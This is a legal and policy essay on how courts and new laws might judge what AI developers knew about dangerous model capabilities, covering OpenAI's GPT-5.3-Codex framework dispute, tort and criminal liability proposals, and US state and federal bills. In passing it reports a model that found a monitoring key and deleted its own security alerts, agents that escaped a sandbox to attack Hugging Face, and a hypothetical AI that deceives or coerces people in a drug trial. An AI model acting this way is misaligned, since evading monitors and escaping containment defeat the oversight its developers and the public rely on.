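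OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The simulated networks, for example, lacked the defences and monitoring that might disrupt a real attack. The security company Irregular also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which involves planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the problems. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. On this evidence, it would be unfair to claim that the company knew in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High.

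OpenAI also limited the release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and put the most sensitive uses behind extra safeguards, including a programme for vetted security professionals.

Those measures were meant to stop people from misusing the model. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model works against its own developer, for example by deceiving it or sabotaging its research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* listed the safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity. One entry required misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use inside the company, and contained no other condition.

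OpenAI answered that the condition was in the risk column of the table that lists the safeguards. There, OpenAI had written that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

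OpenAI needed this reading because it probably could not have met the requirement otherwise. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, even if the rule was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

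The critics' reading is the more natural one, but OpenAI's is not absurd. OpenAI had labelled the column of safeguards "risk-specific", and had described the misalignment risk in the same row as needing both abilities. In April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the text to mean that High ability in cybersecurity triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but qualified this with "probably".

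Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed good grounds to believe that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a command line. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one fell short.

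Some of OpenAI's published evidence supports the Midas Project. The company wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one exercise, the model found a key to the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. Apollo Research, which tested the model for sabotage, warned that its results might weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do. However, OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy requires the model to complete something like a full cyberattack by itself, including tricking people where necessary. The model's failure on every CyScenarioBench problem is evidence that it could not.

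OpenAI treated two uncertain abilities in opposite ways, which looks worst for the company and which any prosecutor would ask about. It could not rule out High ability in cybersecurity, so it assumed that the model had it. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it assumed that the model lacked it and so avoided having to add the extra safeguards. This difference does not prove bad faith, because the model had passed all three cybersecurity tests and OpenAI may honestly have thought that long-range autonomy was much less likely.

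The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit is about other events. Its title page does not cite SB 53, although Bonta does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox, which shows that one of the dangers the company had described in its framework was real. But those agents ran on models other than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not prove that the critics were right in February, that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, or that OpenAI thought it did.

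### SB 53 and the good-faith exception

The act, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also forbids those with annual revenue above $500 million from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

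Neither ban covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions. It cannot use the exception if it honestly believes a model is safe but tested it so badly that no sensible person would rely on the results, or if the statement looks reasonable to outsiders but its own staff did not believe it.

Legislators added this exception late, after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had passed an earlier version of the bill by ten votes to none. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the exception among several changes intended "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress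 still opposed the bill. Anthropic supported it, and Encode, then called Encode Justice, was one of its three sponsors.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that just meets the revenue test, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, although several violations could add up.

The exception may give developers only limited protection, because it applies only to statements. The act separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that provision mentions neither good faith nor any state of mind. Suppose a court decided that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. On the wording of the act, OpenAI's honest belief to the contrary would not excuse its failure to provide them. If that belief was also reasonable, it could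 excuse OpenAI's public claim that it had complied.

OpenAI might also argue that the Midas Project was reading the wrong document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. If that division was already in place in February, a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* might not have been a breach of the act. The defence would be less useful against a charge of misleading the public, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever the developer makes them.

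### Ambiguous rules and private beliefs

In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a company can use a rule's ambiguity as a defence. Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had to report their "usual and customary" prices when they claimed payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health-insurance programmes. They sold many drugs to other customers at a discount but reported higher prices to the government. Whistleblowers sued, with evidence that the companies had believed the discounted prices were their usual and customary ones. The lower court ruled for the companies because the phrase was ambiguous and a reasonable person could have read it in a way that allowed what they did. The court considered it irrelevant whether anyone at the companies had read it that way at the time.

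The justices unanimously disagreed. The whistleblowers had sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly make false claims for government money. The Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed when it made the claim, not on an interpretation its lawyers thought of afterwards. Justice Clarence Thomas gave the example of a driver who sees a sign telling drivers to keep to reasonable speeds. The sign alone may leave the driver unsure. But if a police officer has said earlier in the day that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, and all the other cars are doing 48, the driver may know what the sign means.

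A California court would not have to follow *Schutte* when it interprets SB 53, but the reasoning applies easily to a claim of good faith. The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework would help the company only if, before the release, its staff had sincerely read the text as the company now does. Drafts or messages from early 2025, when staff were writing the table, might show that they had always meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy. It would be very damaging if someone had written in January 2026 that a High rating would trigger the misalignment safeguards, that these would not be ready in time, and that the company needed another reading. OpenAI's remark that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous fits either account.

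*Schutte* also helps honest developers, since a company that sincerely misunderstands a rule does not know that it is breaking it. But the False Claims Act counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so a company can still be liable if it is aware of a substantial risk that its reading is wrong and goes ahead anyway.

### Sincere opinions that mislead

An opinion can be sincere and still mislead people, as the Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in its share offering documents that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued under a law that makes a company liable for false statements or misleading omissions in such documents, even if nobody meant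 to deceive.

The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, and developers make a similar argument. But a company can mislead investors with a sincere opinion if it omits important facts about how it formed that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Elena Kagan's examples included a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer or against its lawyers' advice. A company does not have to disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's uncertainty about a practice that six senior lawyers approved.

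Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "we judge that the model is below the threshold", where the threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If the people who made the decision thought the model was above the threshold, the sentence is false, because it reports a judgement they did not make. The developer might argue that "meaningful" is vague and that a reasonable person could have put the model below the threshold. Under the reasoning in *Schutte*, that argument would not help if the developer's own staff had understood the word well enough to conclude that the model was above the threshold.

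If they did believe the sentence, the next question under *Omnicare* is what basis they had for it. Readers of a system card will assume that the developer tested the model seriously and that the results, on the whole, supported its judgement. The sentence would mislead those readers if the developer had run the main test only once, with no real effort to elicit the model's capabilities, or if most of its biologists disagreed, but probably not if one biologist in ten did.

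A score of 77% against a threshold of 80% is a harder case. The developer may sincerely think the model is below the threshold, but readers would want to know how close it came and that the developer regards its own scores as lower bounds, so leaving out both facts would be risky.

*Omnicare* is a ruling on securities law, and Kagan relied partly on the formality of share-offering documents, where investors do not expect off-the-cuff opinions. A system card has some of the same formality. SB 53 lets developers use one to publish the risk assessments the act requires, so readers are entitled to expect more care from it than from an executive's social media post.

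By this standard, the GPT-5.3-Codex system card holds up fairly well. OpenAI disclosed that it had no robust test of autonomy, had relied on proxies and thought its own rule was ambiguous, and the critics used those disclosures against it. OpenAI's public record of incidents may hold up less well. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that the record leaves out most of the losses of control the company has acknowledged to investigators. Whether such an omission misled anyone would depend partly on whether OpenAI let readers think the record was complete.

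A developer that publishes the weaknesses of its tests is hard to accuse of hiding them, but what it publishes could help a prosecutor who alleges recklessness.

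## The view that the law should ask what the developer ought to have known, or not ask

Internal messages are often the best evidence of what a developer's staff believed, but a plaintiff may never see them. Two groups of legal scholars want cases to depend less on these messages. One group would hold a developer responsible for any danger that reasonable testing would have revealed, whatever its staff believed. The other would make the developer pay for the harm even if no test could have revealed the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known advocate of the second position.

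The first position is mostly existing law. Negligence is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that everyone, including AI developers, has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. In one of their examples, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a worm. In either case, the victims would not have to prove that anyone at the developer believed the model was dangerous.

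Courts already apply constructive knowledge to other risky products. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court described a range of duties that a drug company owes the public. The company may have to issue a warning, strengthen it, or withdraw the drug once it knows or should know that nobody ought to use it.

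By analogy, a developer would have to warn people about abilities that reasonable tests would have found. A warning can help a business decide whether to let an AI agent run its computers. But it would be little use to the people a biological weapon might kill, who are probably not the developer's customers and could not act on it. An attacker might also learn from the warning which model to use. For dangers like that, reasonable care has to mean adding safeguards or not releasing the model.

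Executives' general warnings about AI are weak evidence that a company knew a particular model was dangerous, but they are more useful in a negligence case. When a criminal misuses a product, courts now tend to excuse the maker only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings from experts and developers to count as evidence that it was foreseeable. They add that courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable, partly because the courts thought liability would be bad for society. States could also disagree about whether to protect AI developers, as they do about gun manufacturers.

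### What counts as reasonable testing

A plaintiff in a negligence case still has to show which tests a reasonable developer would have run and how it would have interpreted the results. Jurors can't work this out from common sense, so they would rely on statutes, industry custom and experts.

Violating a statute is often strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. But SB 53 lets each developer define and assess its own thresholds, so a developer that violates its framework has mainly broken its own promise. A developer that follows a weak framework could still be negligent, because courts usually treat complying with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

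Failing to follow industry custom is also strong evidence of negligence, but there isn't much custom to follow. METR found only nine companies with capability thresholds, and even the basic methods vary. For example, OpenAI and SecureBio treat refused questions differently when they score the same kind of test. The companies that set the custom are also the likely defendants, so if they all make little effort at elicitation, each can cite the others' practice in its defense. A jury could still decide that the whole industry tests too weakly, but the plaintiff would need an expert to explain why.

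Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a tougher rule for catastrophes. A developer would owe penalties or extra damages if it had not taken a specific precaution that at least one comparable company took and that might well have prevented the catastrophe. Its directors could also be personally liable. One careful company could then set the standard for all. The rule would work best for a precaution that is easy to identify, such as testing a version of the model without refusals. It would be much harder to apply to elicitation in general, where the difference between companies may be another week of work on prompts.

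Experts may be hard to find. Former employees of the developers founded many of the independent groups that test models, and Ramakrishnan thinks many of these founders probably still have shares in their old companies and friends there. The groups also depend on the developers for access to models. An expert with these ties can give honest evidence, but may not want to give it against a company whose cooperation they need.

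Developers will use their own test results in their defence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. Like Florida, it also alleges that OpenAI rushed its safety evaluation of GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model "passed that testing". On a negligence claim, a jury would have to decide whether the tests were good enough, even if everyone at OpenAI trusted them.

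Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, some plaintiffs would not have to make this argument. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind usually caused by carelessness. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for models that plainly malfunction, for instance by doing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The plaintiff could win without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

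This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, because a person who broke into its servers would have committed a crime. It might not help the families of the four people killed in the earlier hypothetical about a score of 77%, because a model that follows its user's instructions has not obviously malfunctioned. The families could still argue that the developer had trained the model to refuse.

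### Whether a better test would have prevented the harm

If those families persuaded a jury that a reasonable developer would have spent another week trying to elicit the ability, they would also have to prove that the extra week would have saved four lives. They would need to show that the test would have exposed the ability, that the company would then have held the model back or added safeguards, and that this would have stopped the man. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will make this kind of causal link hard to prove.

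The first step may be easier if the company has kept the model, because experts can then run the missing test during the lawsuit. The company's safety framework is good evidence on the second step, since it sets out what the company had promised to do with a model over the threshold. The third step is probably the hardest, because a determined attacker might have got round the safeguards or used another model.

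Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on causation given strong evidence of negligence. If a company failed to warn someone, for example, courts may let a jury find that the person would have heeded a warning, even with little evidence either way. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. A court that followed him could let the families' case go to a jury without proof of each step. But Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this version of the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs.

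### Weil's case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the families would not have to identify a missing test. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that developers will take enough care only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. He wants strict liability for the most dangerous AI development because that development creates risks for people who have no say in it. He also thinks the rule is easier for courts to apply, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

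Weil's main complaint about negligence, in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), is that courts look only at narrow precautions. He gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, checking whether they used well-established safety practices but not whether they should have built such a model.

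Weil's argument is strongest when the developer did everything right. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, he points to failures caused by behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent", where he believes negligence law cannot help. If the best available evaluation would have missed an ability, the developer had no constructive knowledge of it, and under negligence the victims could go uncompensated. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues for strict liability on the ground that developers admit they do not know what their systems can do, so victims should not have to prove negligence. On this view, it would not matter whether OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out a Critical ability amounted to knowledge.

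American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Under one widely used test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil thinks that frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because so few organisations can afford the computing power, and that the real argument is about the first.

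After the Hugging Face attack, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposed applying this doctrine to advanced AI. Porcaro compares AI to blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Under the proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for all of the harm. But courts have traditionally used the doctrine for injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss, so it might not have covered the attack that prompted the proposal. Porcaro thinks courts could extend it to these losses, and that state legislatures could act if courts don't.

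Under strict liability, most arguments about evaluations would no longer affect whether the developer has to pay. The plaintiff would not need to show that the threshold was too high or the elicitation too weak, and the developer could not escape liability by showing that the model had hidden its ability. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation, which can be difficult if an attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately, because the developer would have no record of how the attacker used it.

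The argument about thresholds could also return if the rule covers only models with abnormally dangerous abilities, because someone would have to say which abilities those are. Ramakrishnan accepts, for the sake of argument, that the ability to attack critical infrastructure without human help would count. That leaves open whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software, would count too. Still, the court would be judging what the model could do, using everything learned since its release, instead of what the developer should have concluded from a test score.

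Weil also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. It would apply when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil says this would close a gap in which nobody may be liable. The dispute over foresight would concern the user and those other companies, so the developer's tests would matter much less.

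### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong about what negligence courts can do, because a court can treat the decision to release a model as careless in itself, as *Lance v. Wyeth* shows for drugs. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it accepts the release of a model whose behaviour nobody can predict. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

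Ramakrishnan has the better argument on legal principle, but Weil could still be right about what courts will do. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes reject claims that an activity was too dangerous to carry out at all, and the best precedents come from cases about drugs and cricket.

Misuse is a bigger problem for strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft because the lessons were good. A general rule of strict liability would require it to pay, so it might make the model refuse many harmless requests. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid this result, but courts have generally refused to apply such a rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Dangerous abilities may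 also become common as more companies develop them, and releasing a model that has them would then no longer be an unusual activity.

Weil replies that if AI benefits people who do not pay for it, governments should subsidise those benefits rather than let developers leave the costs of accidents to others. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular request. The developer would still have a reason to refuse if it had to pay for the harm that one user in a million might do, however much public money it received.

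### Harm too large to pay for

Neither rule works well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said he understood the limit on insurance policies to be around $10 billion. That would cover about a thousand deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works somewhat better here, since a company that would go bankrupt either way can still hope to avoid liability by being careful.

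Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, without telling anyone, deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred people harmed, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss.

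Under current law, this would make the developer's state of mind matter again. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove against AI developers. Courts are also reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victim's loss, and the award in his example is 200 times larger. He wants courts or legislatures to change the rule so that even a careful developer could owe punitive damages for risking an uninsurable catastrophe. Until they do, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages will need the same internal warnings and test results as a state attorney general, even under strict liability.

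Evaluations would still matter under Weil's reform, too. The jury would need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and he told AXRP that the estimate should reflect what the people who trained and deployed the system should have thought at the time. Constructive knowledge would therefore help determine how much the developer pays rather than whether it is liable. Weil argues that a jury will be better informed than a regulator because it will have seen how the system failed. But hindsight could inflate the jury's estimate, as in the flood experiment, even if the judge repeated Weil's warning against reading too much into the way a system failed.

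Weil also acknowledges two other weaknesses, that there may be no near misses before a catastrophe and that developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a disaster less likely. To discourage the latter, he would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

His other remedy is compulsory insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough, or persuade investors to put up the money themselves. The developer and its insurer would argue about thresholds and weak tests before anyone was hurt. However, the insurer would be pricing a disaster that has never happened, using tests that may miss a dangerous ability.

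### A crime of failing to prevent harm

A civil case usually depends on a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI after the attack, but formed a partnership with the company to repair the damage. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) considers this a sensible choice for a smaller business that depends on the rest of the industry. But Slabe argues that damages do not express public condemnation, and that a criminal court could also order a company to withdraw a model or reform its safety programme.

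Slabe proposes a new offence, based on a British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a certain level. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack. Neither the company nor the AI would need to have known or intended anything. The company would be acquitted if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

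The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would adapt existing law. An American company can already be guilty of crimes its employees commit at work for its benefit, and Diamantis would treat an AI system under the company's control in much the same way as an employee. Where a crime requires a guilty mind, courts would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

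Slabe would not make the new offence one of strict liability, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and might deter useful work. Slabe is more sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases, where the aim is to compensate victims.

Slabe believes that a responsible developer would have little to worry about. That seems optimistic, because the defence would involve the same arguments about reasonable testing as a negligence suit, but with the burden of proof on the company. Suppose a model had scored 77% and the experts could not agree on whether the developer had tried hard enough to elicit the ability. A jury that could not decide would have to find for the developer in an ordinary negligence suit, but could convict it under Slabe's offence.

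## The view that the law should require tests and protect those who report them

Lawsuits usually begin after somebody has been hurt, and a court then has to work out what a developer believed or should have found. Some legislators and researchers want to settle as much of this as possible in advance by requiring the developer to test its models, an outsider to check the work, and both to file dated reports. If something later went wrong, a court could read what the developer had learned and when.

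The fullest American proposal of this kind is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and other cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road". The bill is not law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

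### What a developer would have to file

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any developer of such a model would have to publish a report with each release, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A large developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. The bill counts a developer as large if it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

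For a very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, the bill adds an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the two checks to marking an essay, with the auditor checking that the student answered the question and the verifier judging the argument.

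Each framework must state the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. As under California's SB 53, the developer chooses these thresholds, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. The bill itself contains no score that a model must stay below and no rule about elicitation, so regulations would have to specify how hard a developer must test.

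The verifier would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to disclose any important limits on that access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would have two weeks to tell the verifier in writing what it was doing about any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough.

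These documents would help the families in the earlier hypothetical about a near-miss score of 77%. A very large developer would have had to publish the score or, if it had grounds to withhold the score from the public, give the government an unredacted copy. The verifier would also have reported at least once in the eight months between the release and the attack. If the verifier had written that the developer put too little effort into elicitation, and the developer had refused to do more, the developer could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk. If the verifier had approved the tests, the developer would have good evidence that it acted in good faith.

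But the documents would not show whether the model had the ability, because the verifier would be interpreting the same unclear score. The bill also does not require a verifier to approve a model before its release, so the first criticism might come when millions of people were already using it.

### False statements and late reports

Section 4 of the bill forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly convey a false impression in the report it publishes with a model. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 has the same exception, but a major difference is that its ban does not contain the word "knowingly".

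Suppose a developer's staff sincerely believe a false statement about their model after one careless test. SB 53's exception would not protect them. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would not need the exception, because they did not know the statement was inaccurate. To decide whether they knew, a court would still have to determine what they believed.

Very large developers would face a stricter rule about the report they send the government after each assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report would be a violation, and the government would not have to prove that the developer knew about it.

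The rule on reporting incidents also depends less on what the developer believed. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Somebody at the company must have learned the facts, but the deadline would apply even if nobody there drew the right conclusion from them, as long as a reasonable person would have.

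Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. They do not include a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The government would learn of such a score through other filings, such as the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers would normally send every three months.

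If the models involved in the Hugging Face attack were large enough for the bill to cover, this rule would have required OpenAI to report by 23 July at the latest, because it identified its own agents as the probable attackers on 20 July. California could argue that staff had learned enough from the alert of 27 June, so the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that agents inside its own research network were still under its control, and the bill does not define "loss of control".

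The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The US Attorney General could sue for it, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

### When breaking the rules becomes a crime

The bill would create only one crime, wilfully breaking an emergency order or getting someone else to break it. If a verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up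 to ten years.

Making it a crime to disobey a government order about a model avoids most of the difficulty of proving what someone knew about the model. The government would serve the company with an order that named the model and described the danger. A prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant wilfully disobeyed the order, but not that the defendant agreed with the government about the test results.

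The Secretary would still have to interpret those results. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported a provisional order. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary might therefore be able to act on evidence that experts disagreed about, if the risk was imminent and the reasons were sound.

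### Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to test their models and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review the findings. According to Quartz (2026), the company wanted penalties tied to a developer's worldwide revenue, and Dario Amodei wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation of AI".

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, wrote that under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

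The draft differs from the FRONTIER Act on who can be an evaluator. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objected that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standards. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits available". A report from an evaluator chosen for being undemanding would be poor evidence that a developer had tested properly.

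The draft would also make it harder to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

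This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would ask whether the Secretary's interpretation was defensible. Anthropic's draft would require the judge to decide what a score of 77% meant, without giving special weight to an evaluator who had spent months studying the model. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the government would probably lose.

A respectable argument for involving a court is that an administration could use a claim of catastrophic risk to punish a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. But a court could check the government's motives and reasoning without repeating the whole technical assessment. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the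 draft's limits on state laws and suggested it would address some other criticisms in later proposals.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have passed laws that use the same basic template as California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

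The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to do so. The act has the same penalties and reporting deadline as New York's law. Like California's SB 53, it also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, whatever the developer believed.

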